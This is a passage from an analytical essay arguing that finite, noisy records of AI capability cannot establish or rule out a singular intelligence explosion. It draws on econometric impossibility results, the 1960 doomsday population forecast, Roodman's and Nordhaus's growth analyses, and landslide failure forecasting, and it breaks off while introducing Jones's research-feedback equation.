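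These delays give strong reason to doubt that chip production could explode within months. They restrain software much less, because it can improve while running on existing machines. In the full-power example above, capability reaches 100,000 after nine years and becomes infinite a year later, with no new machines. A company that started building a gigawatt data centre in year nine would be unlikely to finish it in time to affect the outcome.

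### How much room the limits leave

The arguments that capability can't become infinite still allow enormous growth. If each generation took at least a microsecond, there could be up to a million rounds of improvement every second. The limit of 2^N states for a machine with N bits of memory is even less informative, because N is already around 10^11 for an ordinary laptop, and the number of states doesn't indicate how capable the best one would be.

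The human brain is a better guide to how much growth is possible within power limits. It runs on about 20 watts, so the power of a one-gigawatt data centre could in principle sustain 50 million brains. Nobody knows how to build computers that do a brain's work on so little power, but physics evidently allows it. A population of artificial researchers that large could transform science without approaching Landauer's limit.

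Lower ceilings may well exist, and Ord suggests several. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of a given amount of computing. AI might also lack the data to learn some skills, or the systems might become too large or complex to improve. Any of these limits could stop an explosion early, perhaps before it had much effect. But unlike Landauer's limit, they have no formula that would let an engineer calculate them from a site's power supply.

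A ceiling also needn't slow growth much until capability gets close to it. Multiplying the full-power law by (1 − I/K) stops growth at a ceiling K, which removes the singularity. But if K is a million times the starting capability, capability still reaches half a million times its starting level after 9.4 years, only about six weeks later than without the ceiling.

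## Can a finite, noisy record show what happens beyond it?

Limits on power and hardware do not determine the shape of the growth law, so an operator who wants to know whether growth is singular has to examine the record of capability. That record ends at the highest level AI has reached, and the answer depends on how growth behaves above that level, where there are no data.

### Two laws with the same record

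Suppose that capability I starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that dI/dt = 0.693 × I. It reaches 100 after 6.64 years. Under what we can call the exponential law, the same formula holds forever. Under the switching law, it holds only up to I = 100, and above that level

dI/dt = 0.693 × I²/100

Both formulas give a rate of 69.3 per year at I = 100, so the rate does not jump at the switch. Under the switching law, capability then reaches infinity in 1/0.693 years, or about 1.44 years.

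| Year | Exponential law | Switching law |
|---|---|---|
| 6.64 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 128 | 133 |
| 7.5 | 181 | 246 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,667 |
| 8.08 | 271 | 22,000 |
| 8.09 | 272 | infinite |

A record that stops at I = 100 is equally probable under both laws, because the laws are identical over the range it covers, with feedback elasticity p = 1 throughout. More frequent or more accurate readings in that range don't help distinguish the two laws.

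The example also works without the kink in the switching law at I = 100, which a critic might call unnatural. We can keep the exponential law up to 100 and add the term I² × e^(−1/(I − 100)) to it above 100. Capability still blows up in finite time, but the joined curve is infinitely differentiable, and the part below 100 gives no sign of what happens above it.

Conversely, growth can follow a law that leads to a singularity, then depart from it and stay finite. Let dI/dt = 0.1 × I², starting from 1. Capability reaches 100 after 9.9 years and would reach infinity at year 10, with p equal to 2 throughout. But if the law changes at I = 100 to dI/dt = 10 × I, capability is only 272 in year 10 and about 6 million in year 11, and it is finite on every date. If the rate instead falls to zero at I = 200, capability never passes 200. Five weeks before the apparent singularity, an observer with almost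 ten years of perfect data could not use those data to rule out either outcome.

Records of generation times have the same weakness. Suppose a laboratory's last four rounds of improvement took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If every later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months, counting from the start of the 12-month round. If the rounds stop shrinking at one week, only finitely many fit before any given date.

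These examples support Ord's conclusion that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements at the levels reached so far can't establish or rule out an explosion. He still counts an elasticity above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against. He would also consider how the elasticity has been changing, and how far and how quickly generation times can fall. That approach seems right for forecasting, but limited evidence isn't enough to certify either outcome.

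### Claims that waiting can refute

A finite reading in 2036 would refute a prediction that capability will reach infinity by the end of 2035. But no reading can refute a prediction that it will do so at some unspecified date, because that date may still be in the future.

| Claim | Can a finite record prove it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reaches infinity by the end of 2035 | no | yes, with a finite reading in 2036 |
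| Capability stays finite until the end of 2035 | yes, with the same reading | no |
| Capability reaches infinity at some date | no | no |
| Capability stays finite on every date | no | no |

The philosopher Karl Popper drew attention to the logic behind this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains with two examples. Failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't show that unicorns don't exist. Nobody can prove that all swans are white, although one black swan refutes it. The claim that a singularity will happen at some date is like the claim that unicorns exist. The claim that capability stays finite on every date is like the claim that all swans are white, except that no observation could refute it. Every reading is finite, and even an enormous one is compatible with growth that levels off the next day.

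*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) defines a claim as verifiable if some method never accepts it when it is false and eventually accepts it for good whenever it is true. A claim is refutable if its negation is verifiable. Someone watching an unknown computer program can verify that it halts, but not that it will run forever. A singularity is harder to verify than a halt, because an observer can at least see a program stop.

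A weaker standard, verifiability in the limit, allows a method to be wrong for a while. The claim that a singularity will happen at some date meets this standard. Imagine a forecaster who predicts a singularity by 2030 and adds ten years whenever the deadline passes. If the singularity comes in 2047, the forecaster moves the date to 2050 in 2040 and never has to move it again. If it never comes, the forecaster keeps moving the date forever. But nobody in 2045 can tell which case they are in, so the method can't provide a certificate that an operator needs now.

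### What statisticians have proved about similar questions

The size of a statistical test is the highest probability of rejecting the hypothesis across all cases where it is true. The test's power is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false. For a cautious certificate, the hypothesis to reject is that growth is singular, so the size is the highest risk of certifying a singular system, and the power is the chance that a non-singular system is certified.

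Because records up to I = 100 are equally probable under the exponential and switching laws, any test certifies both equally often. An operator who limits the risk of wrongly certifying a singular system to 5% will therefore certify the exponential system at most 5% of the time, which is no better than certifying at random without looking at the record. For every other non-singular law, we can construct a singular law that produces the same records by keeping the original law up to the highest level that capability can reach during the record and making it quadratic above that.

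Bertanha and Moreira (2016) collect many results of this kind in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*. One general result, from the 1950s, is that a test whose power always exceeds its size by some margin exists only if the models on the two sides stay a minimum distance apart, even after we form weighted mixtures of the models on each side. The distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. This distance is zero for the exponential and switching laws when the record ends at 100.

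In the classic case, Bahadur and Savage (1956, *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*) studied tests of whether a distribution's mean is zero, assuming little more than that the mean is finite. No such test has power greater than its size, and any confidence interval for the mean that always has finite endpoints has a confidence level of zero.

A rare, extreme value can move the mean without appearing in the sample. If a distribution has a mean of 1 and each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being replaced with −99,999, the new mean is zero. A sample of 100 draws misses the extreme value 99.9% of the time, and then looks like a sample from the original distribution. So a test with an 80% chance of rejecting a zero mean for the original distribution has at least a 79.9% chance of wrongly rejecting it for the altered one.

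This theorem covers independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply directly to a growth record. The argument still carries over, and the growth problem is worse because more data wouldn't help. Enough draws would eventually include the extreme value in the example, but under the switching law, any number of readings below I = 100 would give no information about what happens above it.

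Bertanha and Moreira note that statisticians can construct a valid lower bound for certain quantities even when no useful two-sided interval exists. A growth record also gives a lower bound on the total time to infinity, which can't be less than the time that has already passed, but it gives no upper bound.

Some claims can also be refuted even though no test can establish them. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) finds this for checks of an observational study against an experiment. A test designed to establish that the two agree within set limits has no useful power, but a test designed to expose disagreement can detect some disagreements. Similarly, a growth record can refute the claim that capability never grows by more than 100% a year, but can't establish it for levels beyond the record. Refuting the claim wouldn't prove that a singularity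 is coming.

### Nearly identical series with different futures

Economists met a related problem when they tried to classify series such as national output by their long-run behaviour. A trend-stationary series fluctuates around a fixed trend, so the effect of every shock dies away, whereas a series with a unit root contains a random walk that makes part of every shock permanent.

*A critique of the application of unit root tests* (Cochrane, 1991) showed that a finite sample can't reliably separate trend-stationary series from unit-root series. For any trend-stationary series, sample length and tolerance, there is a unit-root series whose likelihood function differs from the original's by less than that tolerance. The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data under each setting of the model. Likewise, any unit-root series has a trend-stationary series this close to it.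 For example, we can add a random walk with steps of 0.001 to noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 readings the walk has typically moved by 0.01, which is lost in the noise, but after 100 million it has typically moved by 10.

Cochrane's result covers a particular family of linear series, and growth laws don't belong to it. But the same trick of adding something tiny works for them:

dI/dt = 0.693 × (I + I²/1,000,000)

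Starting from a capability of 1, this law's growth rate differs from that of yearly doubling by at most 0.01% while capability is below 100, yet capability reaches infinity after 19.9 years. The added term matches the exponential one only when capability reaches a million, a year before the blow-up. Making the added term a million times smaller delays the blow-up to 39.9 years after the start. The same equation applies throughout, so a sufficiently long and accurate record would eventually reveal any particular added term, but for any given noisy record, some added term is too small to detect.

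More data doesn't remove the difficulty if the analyst doesn't restrict the possible models. A consistent test is one whose power against every fixed alternative approaches 100% as the sample grows. In *Near Observational Equivalence and Unit Root Processes*, Faust (1993) showed that without restrictions, the true size of any consistent unit-root test also approaches 100%. This means that at large sample sizes, the test nearly always rejects some series that satisfy the hypothesis.

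Bayesian methods, which update prior probabilities with data, have the same limitation. Faust showed that two priors can give the same predictions for every empirical outcome and still lead to arbitrarily different final probabilities of a unit root. In the growth example, if one analyst gives the switching law a probability of 1% and another gives it 60%, a record that ends at I = 100 changes neither probability.

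Choosing the simplest model that fits only hides the problem. Blough, in *Near Observational Equivalence and Persistence in GNP*, argues that the usual preference for models with few parameters implicitly rules out plausible long-run behaviour. Fitting a power law to capability data has this effect, because the analyst estimates p from the data but assumes that the power law still holds at capability levels above those recorded.

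At year 6.64, no one can know whether the exponential or the switching law holds, but by year 8 the two laws differ more than sixfold. Cochrane's *Comment* (1991) argues, in the case of unit roots, that nothing of economic significance can depend on something that no finite sample reveals. This is a good argument about the literal infinity, but both capabilities are finite at year 8, and the difference between them could be very important even though it was unknowable 16 months earlier.

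Campbell and Perron's 1991 survey, *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, defends unit-root tests as practical ways to choose a good approximation, whatever the true process is. An operator might defend the elasticity test in the same way. But an approximation that is good for the near future can be poor for later. In his comment on the survey, Cochrane simulated a stationary series of 100 periods 5,000 times and fitted two simple models, one to the level of the series and one to its changes. In one of his cases, the model of changes forecast better one period ahead, with a mean squared error of 1.10 against 1.27, but much worse fifty periods ahead, with 71.5 against 47.1.

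### How many observations does the elasticity test need?

Suppose, then, that the operator gives up on the levels above the record and asks only whether p has been above 1 so far. Jafari and colleagues give a formula for the number of effective observations, m, that this takes:

m ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (δ² × τ²)

Here δ is the amount by which p exceeds 1, and σ and τ are the standard deviations of log dI/dt and log I. The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates and are 1.645 and 0.842 for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. To detect p = 1.2 when both standard deviations are 0.5, the operator needs 2.486² × 0.25/(0.04 × 0.25), or about 155 observations.

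σ should measure how far the points scatter around the fitted line, because that scatter determines the precision of the slope, but Jafari and colleagues define it as the total variation in log dI/dt. With p = 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log I, the line alone gives log dI/dt a standard deviation of 0.6, so the total cannot be 0.5. The example makes sense if 0.5 is the scatter around the line, which is the assumption used in the table.

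| True p | Effective observations needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 155 |
| 1.1 | 619 |
| 1.05 | 2,474 |
| 1.01 | about 62,000 |
| 1.001 | about 6.2 million |

Each of these laws has a finite-time singularity if p stays fixed. The last, I^1.001, comes from the earlier comparison of growth laws. At one reading a month, its 6.2 million readings would take more than 500,000 years.

Even 155 observations are hard to get. If capability grows steadily, a standard deviation of 0.5 in log I means that capability rises about 5.6-fold over the window. At one doubling a year, that rise takes two and a half years, so the operator needs an independent reading every six days to collect 155. Quarterly readings would give only ten.

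With ten readings and the same scatter, the test fails to reject "p is at most 1" in 84% of cases when p is 1.2, and in 95% of cases when p is exactly 1. Someone who considered these two values equally likely beforehand should therefore give p = 1 a probability of only 53% after a failure to reject. With 155 readings, that probability would be 83%, which is stronger evidence but still not proof.

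Genin and Kelly build this point into their definition of a test. When a test doesn't reject a hypothesis, it outputs only that one of the possibilities under consideration is true, which the analyst already knew. Jafari and colleagues still count a sustained failure to reject towards a certificate. This rewards bad measurement, because an operator with fewer or noisier readings is less likely to reject the hypothesis and so more likely to pass.

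The remedy is to require the operator to reject the hypothesis that p is at least 1. If the true value is 0.8, this also takes about 155 observations. Rejecting the hypothesis would show that p was below 1 over the recorded levels. The exponential and switching laws would still be impossible to tell apart, since both have p = 1 over those levels.

### Errors that more data do not cure

The formula assumes that the operator measures capability without error. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a series flatten the estimated slope, an effect called attenuation. If log I has a true standard deviation of τ and independent errors with a standard deviation of ν, the estimate tends towards

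p × τ² / (τ² + ν²)

If τ = 0.5 and ν = 0.25, so that errors in capability are typically about 25%, a true p of 1.2 appears as 0.96. More readings with errors of the same size would make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

The bias can also go the other way, because the operator calculates the rate of improvement from the same capability readings. A reading that is too high also makes the gain since the previous reading too high. Jafari and colleagues pair each gain with the reading at its end, so the error raises both numbers and steepens the slope. If capability doubles yearly and the operator takes quarterly readings, a 1% error in a reading changes the gain by about 6%. Errors of 5% could push the estimated slope for ordinary exponential growth several hundredths above 1.

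Frequent readings make the measured gains unreliable. Capability that doubles every year grows by about 1.3% a week. If each reading has a typical error of 2%, the weekly gain has an error of about 2.8%, and roughly a third of the measured gains are negative. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the regression has to omit them, which makes progress look faster than it was.

Jafari and colleagues propose several corrections. One uses an instrument, which is a second series that moves with true capability but whose errors are unrelated to those in the first. A separate benchmark might serve as the instrument, unless the same problem, such as test questions leaking into training data, affects both. Another smooths the original series, assuming that capability follows a slowly changing trend. This reduces noise but can also blur a sudden acceleration, the event the operator most needs to notice.

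Correlated errors reduce the number of effective observations. An unusually easy benchmark, for example, inflates every score until someone replaces it. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8, nine readings give about as much information about a trend as one independent reading. The operator would need about 1,400 readings instead of 155, or one every 16 hours over the two and a half years, and readings that close together would probably be even more strongly correlated. Ignoring the correlation would make the standard error a third of its proper size, and a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them 29% of the time when p is 1. Jafari and colleagues use standard errors that allow for correlation, which reduces this mistake but doesn't recover the information lost to correlation.

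A structural break can make an estimate show feedback where there is none. Suppose that capability grows exponentially from 1 to 10, investors then double the pace by doubling the budget, and capability grows exponentially again from 10 to 100. In both periods p is 1, but a single line fitted to the whole record, with readings spread evenly over log I, gives a p of 1.23. Halving the pace at the same point could hide real feedback by lowering the estimate to 0.97 when p is actually 1.2.

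Economists' conclusions about US output have similarly depended on whether they allow for a break in the trend. Cochrane recounts that output appears to have a unit root when analysts compare it with a single straight trend, but appears stationary around the trend when they allow it to break during the Great Depression.

Jafari and colleagues would search for breaks and analyse each period separately, issuing a certificate only if every period passes. This is sensible, but it requires more data. Cutting a record in half also halves the range of log I in each part, so each half needs 619 observations to detect p = 1.2. The search also can't detect breaks that occur after the record ends.

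### Assumptions that would restore a verdict

Inference is still possible if the analyst restricts the possible models. Cochrane points out that every unit-root test in the literature contains some restriction, and he criticizes researchers who forget it. Faust (1996), in *Near Observational Equivalence and Theoretical size Problems with Unit Root Tests*, adds that the restriction must be severe enough to leave a class of models that is small, in a technical sense, compared with the original.

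Bertanha and Moreira give an example from studies that look for a jump in an outcome at a cut-off, such as the test score below which pupils go to summer school. A steep enough continuous curve can match a jump as closely as we like, so no test can detect a jump unless the analyst assumes a limit on how steep the curve can be. For AI, the analyst would have to assume limits on how the growth law behaves at capability levels above those in the record.

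Jafari and colleagues limit the possible laws by assuming regular variation. This means that the law behaves almost like a power law once capability is high enough, so multiplying I by 10 multiplies the rate by nearly 10^q for some fixed exponent q. They describe the assumption as testable and accept it over a range if the estimated exponents are flat there. But the exponential and switching laws both vary regularly, with q equal to 1 and 2 respectively, and both have a flat elasticity of 1 up to I = 100. The assumption helps only if the analyst also knows that the exponent has already settled within the recorded range of capability.

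Assuming no future breaks doesn't rule out the switching law if it means only that the process stays the same over time, because under that law the rate at each level of capability never changes. To exclude the law, the analyst also has to assume that nothing new happens at higher levels of capability, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

A minimum generation time is easier to defend because it is based on physical delays and doesn't require an estimate of p, but it still allows enormous finite growth.

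| Assumption | What it buys | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The growth law is a power law at every level | Growth is singular if p is above 1 and not otherwise, so an estimate of p gives a verdict unless its margin of error includes 1 | A mechanism that works in the same way at every scale; a good fit over many orders of magnitude is weaker support |
| The law varies regularly, and its exponent has settled within the record | Growth is singular if the exponent is above 1 and non-singular if it is below 1; an exponent of exactly 1 leaves the question open | A theory of AI research that predicts where the exponent settles |
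| Elasticity never exceeds 1 above the levels reached | No singularity | A lasting bottleneck that more capable AI can't relax |
| Elasticity always stays above 1 by a fixed margin | A singularity, with a latest date if the present rate is known | Evidence that every bottleneck weakens as AI improves |
| No future breaks, either over time or at higher capability | Permission to extrapolate the fitted law, whose form still needs its own defence | Stable research methods and a stable division of work between people and AI, which automation is likely to upset |
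| All feedback has a minimum generation time, and each round adds a finite amount | No singularity, whatever the value of p | Unavoidable delays in computing, training or manufacturing; reported generation times show only how long rounds take now |

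## How have singularity forecasts fared in other fields?

An analyst can derive a singularity date from a finite record by assuming that a power law holds at every level. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois did this for world population and got 13 November 2026.

### Infinite population on a Friday

Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different. They communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

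dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

They found 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, and the estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

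The fitted k was 0.990, with a margin of 0.009, which gives a feedback elasticity p of 2.01, with a margin of about 0.01. If that margin is a standard error, the estimate was about 110 standard errors above the threshold of 1. Elasticities estimated from AI data are unlikely to be that far from the threshold. An operator applying the test of Jafari and colleagues would have raised the alarm.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the same equation and the evidence of their time. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that by 1960 the margin was down to about ten years because they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That 4% is measured in years, but the extrapolation covered every population level above about three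 billion.

It is hard to say how seriously they meant the forecast. The paper's subtitle makes it conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and the choice of a Friday the 13th looks like a joke. But they defended their mathematics when demographers attacked it, according to HeadTopics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026). Other people used the forecast as evidence. In 1963, a chemical industry witness cited the coming population explosion to defend pesticides before a Canadian parliamentary committee. The equation also came up in a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court.

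### A fit that outlasted its cause

The table shows what the fitted equation implies at the start of selected years.

| Year | Population on the curve | Yearly growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 billion | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 3.0% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 5.9% |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 34% |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 114% |

The forecast did well for a long time. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, finds population still slightly ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. Population then quickly fell behind the curve. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people,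 according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, a level the curve had passed in 2004. Even if the doomsday date is set 5.5 years later, the limit of the stated margin, and the other constants are unchanged, the formula still gives 33 billion people for that day.

Population growth had begun to slow much earlier. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, puts the peak growth rate at 2.1% in 1968 and notes that it had since halved. (The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak in the early 1960s, within a few years of the forecast.) Population was above the curve at the time and growing faster than the curve, so the slowdown took decades to show up in the total. For about 25 years after the growth rate peaked, anyone who compared the total population with the curve would have found the forecast doing very well.

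This delay matters for anyone who monitors AI by comparing a capability score with a fitted curve. The growth rate shows a change in the law earlier than the level does, but it is much noisier, so a few slow years in the 1970s would not have proved that the law had changed.

Falling birth rates, not famine or lack of space, stopped the acceleration in population growth. Through most of history, as Roodman explains, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people rather than richer people. In the last century or so this reversed. Technology kept improving, but in most of the world women had fewer children as living standards rose. Between 1968 and 2020 population more than doubled while its growth rate halved, so the number of people added each year hardly changed, and the elasticity p had fallen from about 2 to near zero.

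Two thousand years of population estimates could not have revealed this structural break, because it happened at a level of population and wealth that the world had never reached. Von Foerster and colleagues did see one way it might happen. They proposed that society hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the rate is now slightly below that. Their theory of cooperation may even be right, but they were wrong to assume that people would go on using their gains in the same way.

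### Economic output and a date in 2047

Growth in world economic output has slowed less than population growth, so several researchers looked for a singularity in output instead. Michael Kremer, an economist, laid some of the groundwork in 1993. He combined population estimates going back a million years with a theory in which more people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people. In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted hyperbolic curves to very long historical series. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reviews these papers and credits Kremer with unusual statistical care. He complains that the curve-fitting papers typically don't describe their methods precisely and don't appear to produce standard errors.

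Roodman's own model treats history as partly random. A plague or a lucky invention changes output, and later growth starts from the new level. He fitted the model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the preferred fit, a 1% rise in output raises the *percentage* growth rate by 0.55% (standard error 0.05), so p is about 1.55.

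An explosion remained almost inevitable even after he added randomness, which he had hoped would make it only possible. Starting from output in 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69.

That last number isn't a realistic probability, and Roodman doesn't treat it as one; he calls the future it describes impossible. The calculation accounts for historical luck and errors in the estimated constants, but it assumes the equation has the right form. If there is even a 1% chance that the equation stops applying before 2047, as the population equation did, that 1% is far larger than the uncertainty the calculation includes.

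Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted history, which few people in this field have done. For each of 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, he fitted it only to earlier data and checked where the next observation fell in the range of predictions. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly across the range, and the chance of three given observations all landing above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four results since 1990 were all low. So the model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and has overestimated it recently.

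The forecast can also be tested well before 2047. A plain hyperbola with Roodman's exponent and median date has a growth rate of 1.82/(2047 − t), which is 6.5% in 2019, 9% in 2027 and 18% in 2037. World output grew about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. A random model can accommodate some slow decades, but they move the forecast date later. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that fast and slow spells tend to persist, which Roodman's model does not account for, and that allowing for the present slow spell would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

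US income per person has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman points out that standard growth theory produces steady growth only by assuming it. If output can buy more of every input, including better technology, steady growth is a knife-edge case, so the last two centuries may be a pause in a longer acceleration. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers an explanation for both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth that followed. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more labour, capital and technology, which raised output further. Falling birth rates then removed labour from this loop, which can account for 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries.

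If Davidson is right, the population forecast failed for the same reason that economic growth slowed, so the two don't count as independent failures. They also don't show that the feedback loop can't restart, since AI that can do human work would be a kind of labour that output can buy.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps?

All of these fits depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the early data are too poor to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

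Roodman's series shows why. Its first entry, for 10,000 BCE, is $1.6 billion, an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. The next entry is 5,000 years later. If output rose fivefold over such a gap, it could have grown by 0.03% a year throughout, or stood still for 4,000 years and then grown by 0.16% a year for the last thousand. Both histories would produce the same two entries. The output figures before 1800 are also mostly population figures in another form, so they provide little independent confirmation.

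Whether the history of growth points to a singularity depends on which of these descriptions is used. Hanson (2000) modelled world output as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each faster than the last. In the simplest version, output is a sum of three or four exponentials. That sum is finite on every date, so this version contains no singularity, although it covers much the same history as Roodman's hyperbola. In a third model, published by the demographer Ronald Lee in 1988, population and technology raise each other, and both can follow an exponential of an exponential, which is also finite on every date.

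The model without a singularity may be no more comforting. Hanson extrapolated the pattern of past growth modes and suggested that in the next one, output would double in a matter of days. Roodman adds that an endless series of such modes would produce a singularity after all. For that to happen, the modes' durations would have to add up to a finite total, as with Ord's generation times, and three or four past modes are too few to show whether they do.

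### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) asked what else would have to be happening in the economy if computers were about to make growth explode. He used this approach instead of fitting a curve to total output.

Whether cheaper computing makes economic growth accelerate depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Computing gets cheaper fast, but if production still needs a worker for every machine, this soon stops helping. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms replace labour with cheaper machines so readily that the machines' share of total costs rises. Eventually, nearly all production comes from capital that is itself produced by capital, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, slow-growing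 inputs such as labour limit growth. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth stayed unremarkable for decades, then exceeded the range of the chart after about 70 years.

He derived six tests from this model and applied them to US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Various studies | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
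| Accelerating productivity growth | 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income going to capital | 1948–2015 | Weakly positive: up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | 1960–2012 | Weakly positive, though the share of computers themselves fell recently |
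| Hidden gains from computing, visible as faster productivity growth in other industries | To 2014 | Negative: no broad acceleration |

Two of the six therefore pointed weakly towards a singularity, three pointed away and one was unclear. A separate analysis of consumer spending since 1929 found that people spent a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which slows growth a little.

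Nordhaus then projected the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his working definition of a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near and was probably 100 years or more away. In the 2021 published version, he calls the conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warning.

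I trust the negative results more than the dates. A straight-line projection of capital's share can't anticipate the change in trend that the hypothesis predicts. The data also stop around 2015 and describe the whole US economy. If AI began to speed up its own development inside a few laboratories, the national accounts might not show it until the process was well advanced.

Six positive results would not have shown that growth was singular in the strict sense either. Once capital accounts for nearly all production in Nordhaus's model, the growth *rate* rises exponentially with time, so output is roughly an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at any given time. Nordhaus was testing for an economic upheaval, which is arguably more useful than testing for a strict singularity.

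Checking the mechanism behind a forecast can show earlier than curve fitting that the forecast is failing. Someone who had tracked family size in the 1960s and 1970s, instead of total population, could have seen the doomsday equation failing long before 1993.

### Landslides and volcanoes

The same mathematics has a better record in forecasting landslides and volcanic eruptions, which happen repeatedly, than in forecasting population and world output, which each have only one history. The ground often creeps faster and faster before a slope collapses, and small earthquakes become more and more frequent before some eruptions. Engineers and volcanologists use these accelerations to estimate when the slope or the rock above the magma will give way. Volcanologists call this approach the failure forecast method.

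In the simplest case the creep speed v follows

dv/dt = A × v²

which is the hyperbolic law again. The reciprocal, 1/v, then falls in a straight line, and the forecast date is where the line reaches zero. Suppose a slope moves 1 millimetre a day on day 0, 1.25 on day 2 and 5 on day 8. The reciprocals are 1, 0.8 and 0.2, so the line reaches zero on day 10.

The hillside breaks before its speed becomes infinite, and the forecast is useful because it estimates when that will happen. Solomonoff remarked that an infinity usually means the equations are about to fail. Economists can read this as a warning about their models, but this method uses the equation's failure to date the collapse.

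The date is hard to estimate early on, and the estimate becomes precise only when there is little time left to use it. If the forecaster in the example has only the first two readings and the day 2 speed is 10% too low, the line reaches zero on day 18 instead of day 10. If the speed is 10% too high, the line reaches zero on day 7. The same errors on day 8 would move the forecast by only five to seven hours, but just two days would be left. Von Foerster's calculation for Charlemagne and Napoleon also shows precision improving as the predicted date approaches, but the event he predicted never came.

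False alarms and misses occur too. A slope that speeds up after heavy rain can slow down again, and rising magma can stall underground. Some eruptions come with little measurable acceleration. It is also easier to succeed in hindsight than in advance, because an analyst who already knows the date of the collapse can choose the stretch of data that points to it.

The method is still worth using because forecasters have some idea why the acceleration happens. As cracks grow and join up, the remaining rock carries more of the load and cracks faster. Forecasters can also break samples in a laboratory, compare many slopes, and find out how often similar accelerations ended in collapse. A mine manager who knows roughly what a false alarm costs can then decide whether to clear the pit.

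Anyone who fits a hyperbola to AI data has none of these checks. There has been no earlier intelligence explosion, and no series of false alarms to show how often accelerating capability growth slows down. A forecaster can still study the mechanism, as the landslide engineers do, by measuring the share of AI research that AI now does and how much this speeds up the rest.

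## How strong is the feedback in AI research?

Economists have tried to measure this feedback. They estimate how much progress a given amount of research produced in the past, when people did nearly all the work, rather than extrapolating a curve of AI capability. They then work out what would happen if AI did the research.

Most of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

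dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when new algorithms reach the same capability with half the computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because some repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

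The exponent β (beta) represents how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth rate a given team can achieve. If β is above zero, a fixed-size research force can't even keep efficiency growing exponentially.

### When AI supplies the labour

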